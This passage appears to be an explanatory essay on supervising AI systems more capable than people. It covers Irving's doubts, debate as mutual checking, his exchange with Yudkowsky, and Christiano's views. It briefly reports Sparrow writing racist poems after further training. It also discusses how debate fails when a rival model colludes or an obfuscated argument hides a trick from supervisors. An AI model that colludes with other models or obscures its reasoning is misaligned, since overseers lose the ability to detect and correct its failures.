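In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answers. Irving doubts that such evidence will carry over to systems that surpass people. In an interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, recorded in June 2026, he described the leading AI companies' plans as a mix of training models to have good character, having models help supervise one another, and close monitoring. He said this could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He expects a "phase shift" once models are better than their supervisors, and all the data so far come from before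 that point.

Irving's distrust comes partly from experience. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A distilled model could fail in the same way on questions unlike those it was trained on.

He is more hopeful about systems whose parts check each other. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as US Senate majority leader could choose when to hold a vote and would wait until enough opponents had left the chamber. An equally skilled rival could have pointed out the trick, and the other senators could have changed the rule. The analogy shows why debate is appealing, but it depends on the rival not colluding with Johnson and on the senators understanding the trick once someone explains it, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

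Two months later, at the ILIAD III conference in August, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the risks of advanced AI. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the 90-minute exchange, which included a long discussion of how to supervise systems more capable than people. Yudkowsky's opening position was that current human institutions, and any that closely resemble them, cannot align a superintelligence. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

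Irving agrees with Yudkowsky that today's methods are not good enough, and had told Reed that governments should slow AI development now. He also accepts that developers can notice a weak model and try again but may be unable to undo a serious alignment failure, which supports Yudkowsky's pessimism. Irving proposes research that can be done before superintelligence exists. Resolution, the organisation he co-founded, plans to use mathematics and small experiments to reproduce the problems that arise when a model is more capable than its supervisor. A proof that some method must fail would also be useful, because it could justify slowing down or moving effort elsewhere. Even if the research succeeded, Yudkowsky's claim about institutions would still apply, because developers would have to adopt the method and use it correctly before a dangerous failure occurred.

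Christiano now thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. People would then need some way to judge whether the solution was right.
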